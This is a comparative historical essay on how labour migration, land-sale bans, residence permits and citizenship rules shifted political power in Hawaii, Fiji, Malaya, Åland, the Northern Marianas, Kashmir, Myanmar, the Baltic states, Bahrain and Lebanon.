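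In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani, Kalākaua's sister and successor, proposed a constitution that would restore the monarch's powers and Native Hawaiians' votes. A committee of 13 men, mostly American or of American descent, set out to depose her. On 16 January the American minister, John Stevens, landed 162 sailors and marines from a warship. The committee proclaimed a government the next day and Stevens recognised it. One policeman was wounded in the overthrow. The queen had several hundred armed men but surrendered under protest to avoid bloodshed.

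Sugar was only one motive, and some planters opposed annexation because American law would end contract labour, as it did in 1900. Blount blamed Stevens and the troops for the queen's fall, and Cleveland accepted his account and asked the new government to restore her. A Senate committee cleared Stevens and the troops in 1894. The new government refused Cleveland's request and in July 1894 declared a republic, whose constitution kept most Native Hawaiians and nearly all Asians from voting.

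In 1897, 21,269 Native Hawaiians, more than half of their population, signed a petition against annexation, according to Somerville, who cites the historian Noenoe Silva. Supporters of annexation could not get the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs, so in July 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed Hawaii by a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Lawyers still argue about whether this was valid. The people of Hawaii did not get to vote on annexation. The Republic of Hawaii handed over about 1.8 million acres of government and royal land, for which Native Hawaiians received no compensation. Congress apologised in 1993.

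### How workers without a vote shifted power

The imported workers changed who ruled Hawaii mainly through the money their labour made for the planters. Under a treaty, Hawaiian sugar entered the United States duty-free. Hawaii supplied only part of the sugar Americans bought, so the American price still included the duty on everyone else's, and the planters kept the difference. The duty was two cents a pound, according to Econlib. On the 1890 exports it came to about $4.5 million, a third of the value of everything Hawaii exported. Japanese contract workers earned roughly $15 a month. At that rate, a year's wages for all 20,536 plantation workers of 1892 would have been about $3.7 million, less than the planters gained from the treaty in 1890.

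The planters could not have earned this without imported labour. In 1892 the plantation workforce was half the size of the entire Native Hawaiian population. Because the planters could import workers, Native Hawaiians could not put pressure on them by refusing to work.

The men who ruled Hawaii had excluded Asians from voting, partly on the ground that Asians would otherwise outvote everyone else. In 1897 the republic turned away more than a thousand Japanese migrants, and Japan sent a warship in protest. Annexationists in Washington then warned that Japan would take the islands if the United States did not.

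The evidence from Hawaii supports the view that workers with no political rights can strengthen whoever controls their labour, sometimes enough to change a government. Foreign powers had tried to influence the kingdom for several decades without overthrowing it, and the takeovers of 1887 and 1893 both came when a large industry had a great deal to gain or lose from Hawaii's relations with the United States. A few thousand Americans with a warship nearby might still have taken over without the sugar boom, since foreign powers had threatened the kingdom before there was much sugar.

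### Fiji

Britain annexed Fiji in 1874 at the request of leading chiefs. A measles epidemic the next year killed perhaps a quarter of indigenous Fijians. The first resident governor, Arthur Gordon, feared that plantation work would destroy their villages, so he limited it and upheld a ban on selling customary land. But he also needed sugar revenue to pay for the colony, so he turned to India for workers. His protections for indigenous Fijians therefore helped to bring in an Indian population that later outnumbered them.

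About 60,000 Indians came to Fiji between 1879 and 1916 under five-year indenture contracts. Many could not read the contracts they signed, and recruiters told some that Fiji was near Calcutta or hid how hard the work would be. Overseers beat workers, and courts fined or jailed those who did not finish their daily tasks. The labourers called the system *narak*, or hell. After a campaign by Indian nationalists, the colonial government cancelled the last contracts in 1920. Workers could claim a free passage home after ten years, but most stayed. They had not come to take over Fiji, and they were themselves victims of the colonial economy that changed the islands' population.

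| Census year | Indigenous Fijians | Indo-Fijians |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 54% | 39% |
| 1946 | 45% | 46% |
| 1966 | 42% | 51% |
| 1986 | 46% | 49% |
| 2007 | 57% | 37% |
| 2017 | about 62% | 33% |

By 1946 Indo-Fijians outnumbered indigenous Fijians, although mass immigration had ended a generation earlier. Most of the growth came from births in a young population. Indo-Fijians had a few elected seats in the colonial legislature from 1929, and the 1970 independence constitution gave them the same number of reserved seats as indigenous Fijians. The Alliance Party, led by indigenous chiefs, governed for 17 years with some Indo-Fijian support.

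In April 1987 a coalition that relied mostly on Indo-Fijian votes won 28 of the 52 seats. Its leader, Timoci Bavadra, and several of his ministers were indigenous Fijians. On 14 May Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka led soldiers into Parliament and arrested the government. He staged a second coup in September and declared a republic. The army was almost entirely indigenous, so the larger group of voters had no force to defend its victory.

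Rabuka said he had acted to protect indigenous Fijians' land and way of life and to prevent violence. His critics answer that the constitution already protected the land, since the government could not change the land laws without the consent of chiefs' representatives in the Senate. Some scholars see the coup as a defence of the eastern chiefs who had lost office, because Bavadra came from the west and had trade union support. Both explanations may be right, because fear for the land gave the displaced politicians a large following.

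The 1990 constitution reserved the post of prime minister and a majority of seats for indigenous Fijians. Tens of thousands of Indo-Fijians left for Australia, New Zealand and North America. Nobody deported them, but the coups had made their future insecure. Emigration and smaller families reversed the population balance that had alarmed Rabuka's supporters.

Rabuka later agreed to a more equal constitution, and in 1999 Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. A year later gunmen led by George Speight, a businessman, held him hostage in Parliament for 56 days, and he did not return to office. In 2006 the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, overthrew an indigenous nationalist government, saying he wanted to end corruption and racial politics. His 2013 constitution abolished ethnic seats. All voters now belong to one national constituency, and seats are divided among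 parties that win at least 5 per cent of the vote, in proportion to their votes.

Rabuka became prime minister again after the 2022 election, in a coalition with the National Federation Party, which Indo-Fijian cane farmers had helped found. In 2023 he apologised for the 1987 coups. His government now wants a mixed system with 33 constituency seats and 22 party-list seats. The next election, due by 6 February 2027, will still use the 2013 system, according to fijivillage's *PM confirms the next general elections will be held* (2026).

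Rabuka's coalition partners opposed the bill in October 2026, partly because it keeps immunity for people who took part in coups, and Chaudhry called its protection of minorities "deficient" (Naimatau 2026, *Constitution vote hangs in balance*). The government had planned a referendum for 9 December, but Parliament set aside 14 to 18 December to consider the bill, and a referendum will follow only if it passes (Naimatau 2026, *Parl't approves extra week for Constitution Amendment Bill*). John Fatiaki, a member of the review commission, told a conference that Fijians had never voted directly on any of their four constitutions (Nagatalevu 2026, *Constitutional reform could pave way for historic referendum*).

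### Malaya

Malaya was a group of Malay sultanates under British control. Indians came mainly to work on its rubber plantations, while most Chinese migrants came through Chinese recruiters and relatives to mine tin or to trade. By 1931 Malays and migrants from the neighbouring islands together made up less than half of the population, including Singapore. In 1946 Britain proposed a union with equal citizenship for most residents. Malays protested so strongly that in 1948 Britain replaced it with a federation that protected the sultans and made citizenship harder to get.

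An alliance of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties negotiated Malaya's independence. Under the 1957 constitution, everyone born in the country from then on became a citizen, and many existing immigrants could apply on easy terms. In return, the constitution recognised a "special position" for Malays, with reserved shares of government posts, scholarships and business licences. Malay became the national language and Islam the official religion. Malaysians still argue about whether this bargain was permanent. An independent commission had proposed reviewing the Malay preferences after 15 years, but the constitution set no time limit. After deadly riots in 1969, the government extended the preferences.

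Singapore, whose population was about three-quarters Chinese, threatened this balance when it joined the new federation of Malaysia in 1963. The federation took in two territories on Borneo partly to offset Singapore's Chinese population. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's leader, campaigned for a "Malaysian Malaysia" in which no group had special rights. After riots between Malays and Chinese in 1964, the prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, decided that only separation could prevent worse violence. On 9 August 1965 Parliament voted 126 to 0 to let Singapore go. Lee described it as an expulsion, but records released later show that his finance minister had helped to negotiate it. The new border restored the Malays' lead over the Chinese without moving anyone, so it was a soft form of demographic engineering in Morland's sense.

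### Who gained

The sponsors gained most in Hawaii, where five firms controlled 96 per cent of the sugar crop by 1933. The Australian company Colonial Sugar Refining dominated Fiji's sugar industry and profited for decades, but it never needed to seize the government because Britain already ran the colony. It sold its mills to the state in 1973. British rubber companies in Malaya also made large profits and kept their estates after independence.

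Many of the newcomers' descendants did better than the first workers. American law barred Asian immigrants in Hawaii from becoming citizens until the 1940s and 1950s, but their children were citizens by birth and voted in large numbers in 1954, when the Democrats ended decades of control by the planters' Republican Party. Chinese and Indian Malaysians obtained citizenship but not equal treatment. Indo-Fijians built farms and businesses and entered the professions, yet each of the three coups before 2006 removed either a government that many of them had supported or the constitution under which it had been elected.

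Native Hawaiians lost the most, because they had little land and no army that could resist the United States when the planters turned against the monarchy. Indigenous Fijians kept both land and an army, and regained their majority at the Indo-Fijians' expense. Malays kept political control without a coup, partly because they negotiated early. In 1955 they were about half of the population but more than four-fifths of the voters, since few immigrants were yet citizens, so their leaders could offer citizenship in exchange for guarantees. Native Hawaiians, by contrast, lost control of their government before they became a minority of the voters.

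## Rules that stop outsiders buying land or settling

Malay leaders negotiated protections while Malays were still most of the voters. Some other communities acted earlier, so that they would not have to bargain while their majority shrank. They obtained laws that stop outsiders from buying land, settling, or voting before they qualify.

A ban on land sales protects a Māori community from an indebted owner whose sale could begin the break-up of its holding, but it does not limit how many tenants arrive. A waiting period for the vote only delays the point at which settlers match incumbents. In the earlier example of 5,000 settlers a year joining 100,000 incumbents, the two groups are equal in number after about 22 years. If each settler has to wait five years to vote, the two groups have equal numbers of voters after about 27. A test that most newcomers fail has a much larger effect. If only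 one in five ever qualifies, and the children of the rest don't qualify either, newcomers never become half of the electorate.

### The Åland Islands

Åland is a group of islands between Sweden and Finland with about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. Sweden lost Finland and the islands to Russia in 1809. When Finland became independent in 1917, most Ålanders wanted to rejoin Sweden. Finland offered them autonomy in 1920, but they refused it, and the dispute went to the League of Nations. In June 1921 the League's Council gave Finland sovereignty and required it to protect the islanders' language, culture and customs.

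Sweden and Finland then agreed on detailed terms. If an owner sold land to an outsider, the province, the municipality or any legal resident could buy it instead, at a price that a court would set if necessary. Finnish citizens who moved to Åland had to wait five years to vote in local elections. Municipalities did not have to pay for schools that taught in any language but Swedish.

The current law, which took effect in 1993, uses a status called the right of domicile. In Finlex's English translation of the *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021), children who live in Åland and are Finnish citizens have this status if either parent does. Other Finnish citizens, whatever their ancestry, can apply after five years of unbroken residence if they speak satisfactory Swedish. The Åland government must approve the application unless it has persuasive reasons to refuse. People lose the status if they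 live outside Åland for more than five years, according to Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile*.

In Åland, people with the right of domicile can buy land without a permit, and only they can vote or stand in elections to the regional parliament. Others can live there and rent a home freely, and a newcomer with a permanent job may get permission to buy a plot of under 4,000 square metres in a residential area. After five years the government generally grants land permits without restriction, according to Åland Living. Every company needs a business licence, and so do most sole traders who lack the right of domicile and have lived there for less than five years, according to the Finnish Patent and Registration Office's *Conducting business in the Åland Islands*.

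Finland's entry into the European Union threatened this system, because EU law generally lets citizens of one member state buy property and do business in another. The 1994 accession treaty therefore included a protocol that let Åland keep the restrictions on land and business in force on 1 January 1994, with the stated aim of maintaining a viable local economy. The exception covers only existing rules, so Åland cannot use it to impose much stricter ones.

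Under the League's guarantee, Ålanders could send complaints to its Council, but no international body took over that role when the League dissolved. The Åland Islands Peace Institute (2025) describes repeated proposals to "unfreeze" this complaint mechanism, which Ålanders and the Finnish government have discussed since 2010 as part of a revision of the Autonomy Act.

Swedish speakers still made up about 87 per cent of Åland's population in 2017, while 8.1 per cent had a first language other than Swedish or Finnish, according to World Autonomies. The restrictions probably helped, but no one has made a determined effort to settle outsiders there, and Finland has not encouraged its people to move. If one Finn in 180 did, the newcomers would outnumber the islanders, and after five years any who had learned Swedish could vote.

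### Land that outsiders can only rent

In Fiji, the colonial government upheld a ban on selling customary land from the 1870s. Chiefs had already sold a good deal of land by then, and Britain confirmed settlers' title to roughly a tenth of the country. In 1905 Governor Everard im Thurn allowed sales again, and owners sold about 100,000 acres, or about 2 per cent of Fiji's land, before the government in London restored the ban a few years later.

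Indigenous groups now own nearly 90% of Fiji's land, and a public trust leases it out for them. The ban on selling this land did not stop Indo-Fijians from becoming the larger group by 1946, but it left most of their cane farmers as tenants. Many of their 30-year leases expired from 1997 onward, and when landowners declined to renew them, thousands of families had to leave farms their parents had worked.

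The Northern Mariana Islands, in the western Pacific, restrict land ownership by descent. In 1975 the islands agreed to a political union with the United States, which had administered them for the United Nations since 1947. The agreement required the islands' government to keep outsiders from acquiring long-term interests in land until 25 years after the trusteeship ended, and allowed it to keep doing so afterwards. Article XII of the islands' constitution, in force since 1978, therefore limits ownership to people of "Northern Marianas descent". The term originally covered US citizens or nationals with at least one quarter Chamorro or Carolinian blood, plus children they adopted. Outsiders could lease land for up to 40 years, a limit that a 1985 amendment raised to 55.

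In 1978 a Philippine-owned company leased a plot for 30 years with an option for 20 more, ten years over the limit. When the owner sued to cancel the lease, the company argued that Article XII violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 1990. In its amended opinion, *Wabol v. Villacrusis* (1992), the court explained that only "fundamental" rights apply automatically in territories that Congress has not fully incorporated into the United States. The judges decided that enforcing this right in the islands would be "impractical and anomalous" because land was scarce and held families together, and the islanders would not have joined the union without the restriction. They wrote that the Bill of Rights was not meant "to operate as a genocide pact for diverse native cultures".

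The court did not hold that Article XII would survive ordinary equal protection review, and it admitted that the company's complaint about the article's imprecision would have had "substantial force" under such a review. It also refused to shorten the lease to 40 years, so the company lost the whole lease. As in Fiji, a land rule alone did not keep the islanders in the majority. By 2000 more than half of the residents were Asian, many of them on temporary contracts in garment factories.

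### India's Inner Line

In 1873 British officials drew a boundary, the Inner Line, along the hills of north-east India. Like the line of 1763 in North America, it was partly meant to stop settlers and traders from starting expensive wars. Indians from other states still need a permit to enter Arunachal Pradesh, Nagaland, Mizoram and, since December 2019, Manipur. The 1873 regulation also bars outsiders from acquiring land beyond the line.

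The Indian permit restricts residence, which the Fijian and Marianas rules do not. In the 2011 census, members of recognised tribes made up 94 per cent of the population in Mizoram, 86 per cent in Nagaland and 69 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh, where the central government had settled refugees in the 1960s. India also reserves nearly all the seats in those three state assemblies for tribal candidates.

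### Jammu and Kashmir

Jammu and Kashmir, then India's only state with a Muslim majority, lost its restrictions on outsiders in 2019. They dated from 1927, when its Hindu maharaja reserved land and government jobs for the state's own subjects, partly because educated local people resented competition from Punjabis. India kept the system after the state joined it in 1947. Article 35A, added to the constitution by presidential order in 1954, let the state legislature define "permanent residents" and reserve for them land, state jobs, scholarships and the right to settle. The test for permanent residency used 14 May 1954 as its reference date, according to Singh's *Over 83,000 non-locals issued domicile certificates since 2022*. Unlike in Åland, later arrivals could not qualify simply by living in the state and learning the language.

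On 5 August 2019 the Indian government ended Article 35A, along with Jammu and Kashmir's wider autonomy under Article 370, and Parliament voted to split the state into two territories under closer central control. The change formally needed the state government's consent, but the state had no elected government, so the governor, a central government appointee, gave it. The authorities sent in extra troops, detained thousands of people, including three former chief ministers, and cut phone and internet connections.

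The government argued that the old rules had kept out investment, encouraged separatism and denied equal rights to Indian citizens. It pointed to Hindu refugees who had fled Pakistan in 1947 and whose grandchildren still could not vote in state elections. It also cited sanitation workers whom the state had recruited from Punjab in 1957. The only state job their descendants could get was cleaning, whatever their qualifications.

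Critics feared that the government wanted to change the region's Muslim majority, and objected that it had not consulted residents. The separatist leader Syed Ali Geelani had warned of a "demographic threat" as early as 2008, though few took him seriously then, according to the Kashmir Times. In Hindu-majority Jammu, people also worried about jobs. The analyst Kanwal Singh told ThePrint that most young people there depend on government posts, for which outsiders could now compete.

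Under rules issued in 2020, people were eligible for those posts if they had lived in the territory for 15 years, or had studied there for seven years and taken school exams. Children of some central government officials also qualified. A separate change let any Indian citizen buy non-agricultural land in the territory, and Indian citizens who live there can now register to vote in its elections.

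In April 2025 the local government disclosed that in about two years it had issued 83,742 domicile certificates to people who were not permanent residents under the old rules, the Deccan Herald reported. That was 2.4 per cent of the 3.51 million certificates issued in the period, a total given in Madhyamam's *J&K granted 83,700 'non-state subjects' domicile certificates*. *Only 870 domicile certificates issued to non-locals* (Bhat, 2025) reports that Altaf Bukhari, who leads a local party, disputed the figure and put the number of non-local recipients at 870. The government did not say who the recipients were or where they came from.

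The larger number mostly measures how many existing residents gained rights, though many people misread it as a count of new settlers. Anyone who met the 15-year test by 2025 had moved there by 2010, and a person who arrived just after the 2019 change will not meet it until 2034. Some recipients may have qualified through study or a parent who was an official.

Land purchases are a better guide to new arrivals, though buyers may not move in. Between October 2019 and October 2025, 631 outsiders bought just over 386 kanals, or about 48 acres, according to official figures reported by Greater Kashmir. Slightly more than half of the land was in the Jammu region. More than half of the purchases came in the last two years, according to the yearly counts in Kashmir Post's *631 Non-Residents Bought 386 Kanals in J&K Since 2019*. Six years after the rule ended, there was no sign of enough settlement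 to change the majority.

Militants have repeatedly killed migrant workers, which has probably deterred some settlers. In April 2025, two weeks after the government disclosed the certificate figure, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near the town of Pahalgam. A militant group claimed the attack and cited the certificates as a reason, but later withdrew its claim.

In December 2023, India's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the end of the special status. It found fault with one step in the procedure but held that the arrangement had always been temporary and that the president had the power to end it. It also ordered an election by September 2024 and told the government to restore statehood as soon as possible. The opposition National Conference won the election, and its leader, Omar Abdullah, became chief minister of a territory whose police still answer to the central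 government.

In November 2026 Abdullah asked again why statehood had not returned (Wani 2026, *Where has our state gone?*). On 30 November the home minister, Amit Shah, repeated the promise to restore it but gave no date (The Hitavada 2026, *Centre committed to restoring J&K's Statehood*). Some local preferences have survived or returned. For example, new rules reserve a quarter of admissions and jobs at private universities for people with domicile status (Kashmir Life, *Jammu Kashmir Notifies Private Universities Rules 2026*).

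### What the restrictions cost

Landowners who can sell only to members of their own community usually get a lower price. Campaigners against Article XII argued, in a piece reposted by Overseas Territories Review (2012), that a few buyers could control what owners received. The governments that made themselves the only permitted buyers of Native American and Māori land kept prices down in the same way. But the higher price that owners could get from outsiders would help only families who sold, and it might tempt more of them to sell.

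Restrictions also make it harder to borrow, because a bank that cannot take the land, or can resell it only to a few people, has less reason to lend against it. This is hard to fix because the same rule protects families from losing land to creditors. Manny Gregory T. Castro, a senator in the Northern Marianas, proposed allowing 99-year leases to attract more investment. Erediano reports in *Legislative initiative to extend land lease terms to 99 years* that owners would receive a fixed rent and a share of revenue or profit, with a review at least every 20 years. Under a lease that long, a family would still give up use of the land for about three generations.

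Rules based on descent can exclude a community's own children. In the Northern Marianas, someone with one Chamorro grandparent and three from elsewhere met the one-quarter test. If that person married an outsider, their children were one-eighth Chamorro and could not own the family's land. In 1997 the Northern Marianas Supreme Court upheld an order that gave a woman's land only to heirs who met the test, which excluded some of her grandchildren. Wolfe described how similar rules reduced the number of Native Americans with a claim to land. *House Legislative Initiative 18-1* (Commonwealth Election Commission, 2014) proposed replacing the one-quarter requirement.

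American courts have been much stricter about rules that use descent to decide who can vote. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) the US Supreme Court struck down a Hawaiian law under which only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 could elect the trustees of an agency for Native Hawaiians. The court ruled seven to two that the state was using ancestry as a proxy for race, which the Constitution forbids in elections. The Northern Marianas had a similar rule for referendums on Article XII. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that all qualified voters must be able to take part, as RNZ's *Non-indigenous CNMI voters can now vote on land issues* (2014) reported, and the appeals court agreed in 2016. Descent can still decide who buys land there, but voters of any descent can help to repeal that rule.

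### Which rules lasted

| Place | Rule dates from | Can outsiders buy land? | Can they settle? | Who can end the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | 1921 | With a permit | Yes | The Finnish and Åland parliaments together |
| Fiji | 1870s | Not customary land | Yes | Parliament and voters in a referendum |
| Northern Marianas | 1978 | No, but they can lease it | Yes, under US immigration law | Local voters, since 2011 |
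| Inner Line states | 1873 | No | With a permit | India's Parliament; Nagaland and Mizoram must consent to changes in land law |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 1927, ended 2019 | No | Not permanently | India's president, with the state government's consent |

Åland and Jammu and Kashmir both had a formal veto over changes. Åland's veto has held because its elected parliament exercises it, by a two-thirds majority, and because Sweden and the EU would notice if Finland ignored it. In Kashmir, the central government could suspend the elected legislature and get consent from its own appointee instead. India also treated outside interest in Kashmir as interference, especially when it came from Pakistan, which claims the territory. Finland faced no armed revolt in Åland and had little to gain from removing the rule.

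Fiji's ban has survived every change of constitution, largely because indigenous Fijians dominate the army and no party can win their votes if it threatens their land. In the Northern Marianas, support for Article XII has continued past the 25 years for which the agreement with the United States required the article. The islands' House of Representatives rejected one proposed amendment by 14 votes to 2, a day after residents tore up or threw aside copies of it, according to the Saipan Tribune's *House kills Article 12 initiative*.

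Each of the five rules took effect before outsiders were a majority, so the comparison can't show how much timing matters. Some evidence comes from Tripura, another state in north-east India, which had no Inner Line permit when Bengali refugees came from what is now Bangladesh, mostly after the partition of 1947. The tribal share of the population fell from about half in 1941 to 28 per cent in 1981. A 1960 law restricted sales of tribal land to outsiders, but by then much of the land had changed hands and tribal people were less than a third of the population. Settlers and their descendants had most of the votes that decided how strictly the state enforced the law. An insurgency over land and migration began in the following decades.

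## Deciding who counts: citizenship, voting rolls and fixed group shares

Settlement usually takes decades to change which group is in the majority. A government can get the same result in a day, without anyone moving, by changing the rules on who can be a citizen or vote. Suppose a country has 60,000 voters from one group and 40,000 from another. If the government cancels the citizenship of a third of the larger group, the groups have equal numbers of voters. Giving citizenship to 20,000 foreign residents who side with the smaller group does the same. A government can also preserve the existing balance by fixing each group's share of seats or by closing the voting roll to later arrivals.

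### Burma and the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from northern Rakhine, in Myanmar (formerly Burma), on the border with Bangladesh. Myanmar's governments call them Bengalis and say most descend from labourers who came under British rule, which began there in the 1820s, or from people who entered illegally after independence. Many Muslims did arrive in the colonial period, but others were there earlier. In 1799 Francis Buchanan, a Scottish doctor, recorded that Muslims long settled in the area called themselves "Rooinga".

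This history had little effect on anyone's citizenship when Burma became independent in 1948. According to E-International Relations' *Problems with Facts about Rohingya Statelessness*, people whose families had lived in the country for at least two generations were citizens, and identity cards at the time did not record race or religion.

The *Burma Citizenship Law* of 1982 tied full citizenship to ancestry, granting it at birth to members of eight named peoples and of other groups that had settled before 1823, just before Britain's first war with Burma. The ruling council could decide which other groups qualified. Many people with later roots could only become "associate" or "naturalized" citizens. A family that had arrived before independence but had never applied for citizenship had to give "conclusive evidence" to a panel of three ministers, which ruled on each case. The panel could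 also revoke associate or naturalized citizenship for disloyal speech.

This law provided that anyone who was already a citizen would remain one, although journalists often write that it took citizenship away from the Rohingya. E-International Relations argues that officials made the Rohingya stateless by breaking the law. After a new junta took power in 1988, registration officers refused most Muslims near the border the new pink identity cards. They kept the green cards that people had handed in and issued white cards meant for people waiting for documents. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) also blames "discriminatory and arbitrary application" of the law. But the text made it easier for officials to deny the Rohingya citizenship, because the government alone decided which peoples were native and never recognised the Rohingya as one.

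More than a million Rohingya who held white cards could vote in 2010, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya-based Party Urges Myanmar to Allow The Muslim Minority to Vote*. The government cancelled the cards in February 2015. According to The Nation's *How the Rohingya Have Been Excluded From Myanmar’s Landmark Elections*, officials then barred Shwe Maung, a sitting Rohingya member of parliament, from running for re-election because they did not consider him a full citizen. The Rohingya still had no vote when Myanmar held elections in December 2025. In The Jakarta Post's *Stateless Rohingya rue Myanmar's election from exile* (2025), refugees in Bangladesh said the result would make no difference to them.

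In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, Myanmar's army burned villages across northern Rakhine and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the court's first such finding against any state. It rejected Myanmar's defence that the army had been fighting insurgents, and found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

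In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice counts discriminatory legislation among the factors relevant to genocidal intent, along with the destruction of Rohingya villages combined with the organised resettlement of other communities in the same areas. Stewart (2026) notes in *In Gambia v. Myanmar, the ICJ Links Statelessness to Genocide* that the court had not previously addressed the rights of stateless people. The court ordered Myanmar to let the refugees return safely, but it cannot enforce the order. In *Myanmar*, a statement for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, Velez (2026) argues that justice also requires an end to the laws and practices that deny the Rohingya citizenship.

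The citizenship rules took away the Rohingya's votes and much of their legal protection, but the three largest departures of Rohingya from northern Rakhine, in 1978, 1991–92 and 2017, all followed military operations.

### Latvia and Estonia

Latvia and Estonia also tied citizenship to a date, but the people they excluded had arrived under foreign rule. The Soviet Union annexed both countries in 1940, and after the war workers and soldiers moved in from Russia and other Soviet republics. In *Report on Citizenship Law*, Järve and Poleshchuk (2019) put the non-Estonian share of Estonia's population at around 10 per cent in 1940 and 38.5 per cent in 1989. Latvians fell from about three quarters of Latvia's population before the war to 52 per cent in 1989. Soviet deportations, wartime deaths and flight to the West had also reduced the native populations.

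When the two countries regained independence in 1991, their governments argued that the annexation had been illegal and so the pre-war republics had never ceased to exist. Citizenship therefore belonged to people who had held it in June 1940 and to their descendants. The rule did not mention ethnicity. In Estonia about 80,000 non-Estonians qualified, while ethnic Estonians who had moved to the country after 1940 had to apply, though at first without a language test. Nearly everyone else had to meet a residence requirement and pass a test in Estonian, a language unrelated to Russian.

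The change immediately shrank the electorate. In the March 1991 referendum on Estonian independence, 1,144,309 people had the right to vote. In the summer of 1992 only 689,319 could vote on the new constitution, 40 per cent fewer. Every member of the parliament elected that September was an ethnic Estonian.

Supporters of the rule said that nobody had asked Estonians or Latvians whether they wanted the newcomers. If everyone present in 1991 became a citizen, they argued, the occupation would keep shaping the politics of the states it had abolished, and Russian troops remained there until 1994. Critics replied that the newcomers had moved within what was then a single country, and that many of their children had never lived anywhere else. Järve and Poleshchuk quote the lawyer Rein Müllerson, who called a return to the old legal position after fifty years "often more a legal fiction than a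 reality".

Public support for limiting citizenship to descendants of pre-1940 citizens seems to have depended partly on how many settlers there were. In a 1993 survey, 44 per cent of respondents in Estonia and 52 per cent in Latvia wanted this limit, but only 12 per cent in Lithuania did. The Soviet Union had annexed Lithuania too, but Lithuanians were still about 80 per cent of its population, and the government offered citizenship to nearly all residents.

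Unlike Burma's rules in practice, the Baltic rules let most excluded people qualify for citizenship later. Estonia had naturalised about 163,000 people by September 2019, although the yearly number fell from 22,773 in 1996 to 8,124 in 1997 after a harder test was introduced. Non-citizens fell from about 32 per cent of the population in 1992 to 15.6 per cent in 2018, and by then many of them had taken Russian citizenship. In Latvia, people with the special status of "non-citizen" fell from almost 30 per cent of the population in 1996 to 8.7 per cent, or about 160,000, in 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Deaths and emigration account for part of that fall. Since 2020 the children of two non-citizens have been Latvian citizens from birth, unless their parents choose another nationality.

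Estonia has since narrowed non-citizens' voting rights. Until 2025, permanent residents of any nationality could vote in local elections, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. International IDEA (2024) reported that about 83,500 Russian citizens lived in Estonia and that roughly a third of them had voted in local elections. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonian politicians argued that citizens of a hostile state should not choose local councils. In March 2025 parliament voted 93 to 7 to end local voting rights for citizens of non-EU countries and, from 2026, for stateless residents. The city council of Kohtla-Järve, in the largely Russian-speaking north-east, challenged the amendment. The Supreme Court upheld it but warned against changing the rules so close to an election, according to ERR News' *Top court*.

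### Bahrain's new citizens

A government can also enlarge a group by choosing whom to naturalise. Bahrain, an island monarchy in the Gulf, has a Sunni ruling family and, by most estimates, a Shia majority among its citizens. Opposition groups accuse the government of naturalising tens of thousands of foreign Sunnis, many of whom came from Jordan, Syria, Yemen and Pakistan to serve in the police and army. In 2006 Salah al-Bandar, a government adviser, released documents that he said showed a secret programme by senior officials to weaken the Shia, partly through naturalisation, and the government deported him.

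Bahraini officials deny that they naturalise people by sect and say they apply a law that requires 15 years' residence for Arabs and 25 for others. But the law also lets the king make exceptions, and the government does not publish naturalisations by sect, so outsiders cannot check the officials' claim. The last census to record sect was in 1941, when the Shia were just over half of the population. The political scientist Justin Gengler estimated from a 2009 survey that they were about 58 per cent of citizens. If he is right, the Shia were still a majority in 2009, though naturalisation may have reduced their share.

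The new citizens have probably helped the monarchy more as police and soldiers than as voters, because the elected chamber has little power over the ruling family and a court dissolved the main Shia party in 2016. The government has also revoked citizenship, citing security. Rights groups counted 990 people who lost it between 2012 and 2019, many of them Shia opponents. In 2019 the king restored it to 551 of them.

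### Lebanon's fixed shares

Lebanon's leaders fixed each religious community's share of power so that changes in the population would not affect it. A 1932 census, taken under French rule, found that slightly more than half of the population was Christian. Officials had counted many emigrants, most of them Christian, and left out some residents, so historians dispute how large the Christian share was. Lebanon's leaders relied on this result in the National Pact, an unwritten agreement they made at independence in 1943. Under the pact, the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Christians would hold six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a category that included the Druze.

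Lebanon has never held another census, largely because a new count could reopen this bargain. Christians emigrated in larger numbers and had smaller families, and by the 1970s most observers thought Muslims were the majority. Muslim leaders' demands for a larger share, the presence of Palestinian armed groups and the rivalry of outside powers all helped cause the civil war of 1975 to 1990.

In October 1989 surviving members of Lebanon's last elected parliament met at Taif, in Saudi Arabia, and agreed to divide the seats equally between Christians and Muslims. Since 1992 parliament has had 64 members from each group. The Taif agreement also moved much of the president's power to a cabinet with equal numbers of each. The Christian share of seats has changed only once since 1943, from 54.5 to 50 per cent, and only after a war that killed perhaps 150,000 people.

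As the population changes, a fixed share gives one community more and more seats per head than the other. The table shows how many times as many seats per head Christians have as Muslims under each ratio.

| Christian share of voters | Six to five | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 35% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Voting rolls, which record each person's sect, suggest that Christians are now about 35 per cent of registered voters. At that share, the equal split leaves them with almost twice as many seats per registered voter as Muslims, so Taif removed only part of the imbalance.

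These figures compare communities, not the weight of individual votes. Everyone in a district votes for all of its seats, so Muslim voters help to choose many of the Christian members. Some Christian politicians therefore want each sect to elect its own members. Christian members would then depend on Christian voters, but a Christian's vote would count for almost twice as much as a Muslim's.

Taif was meant as a step towards a system without religious quotas. It called on parliament to abolish political sectarianism in stages and to create a senate representing the communities, but no parliament has done either.

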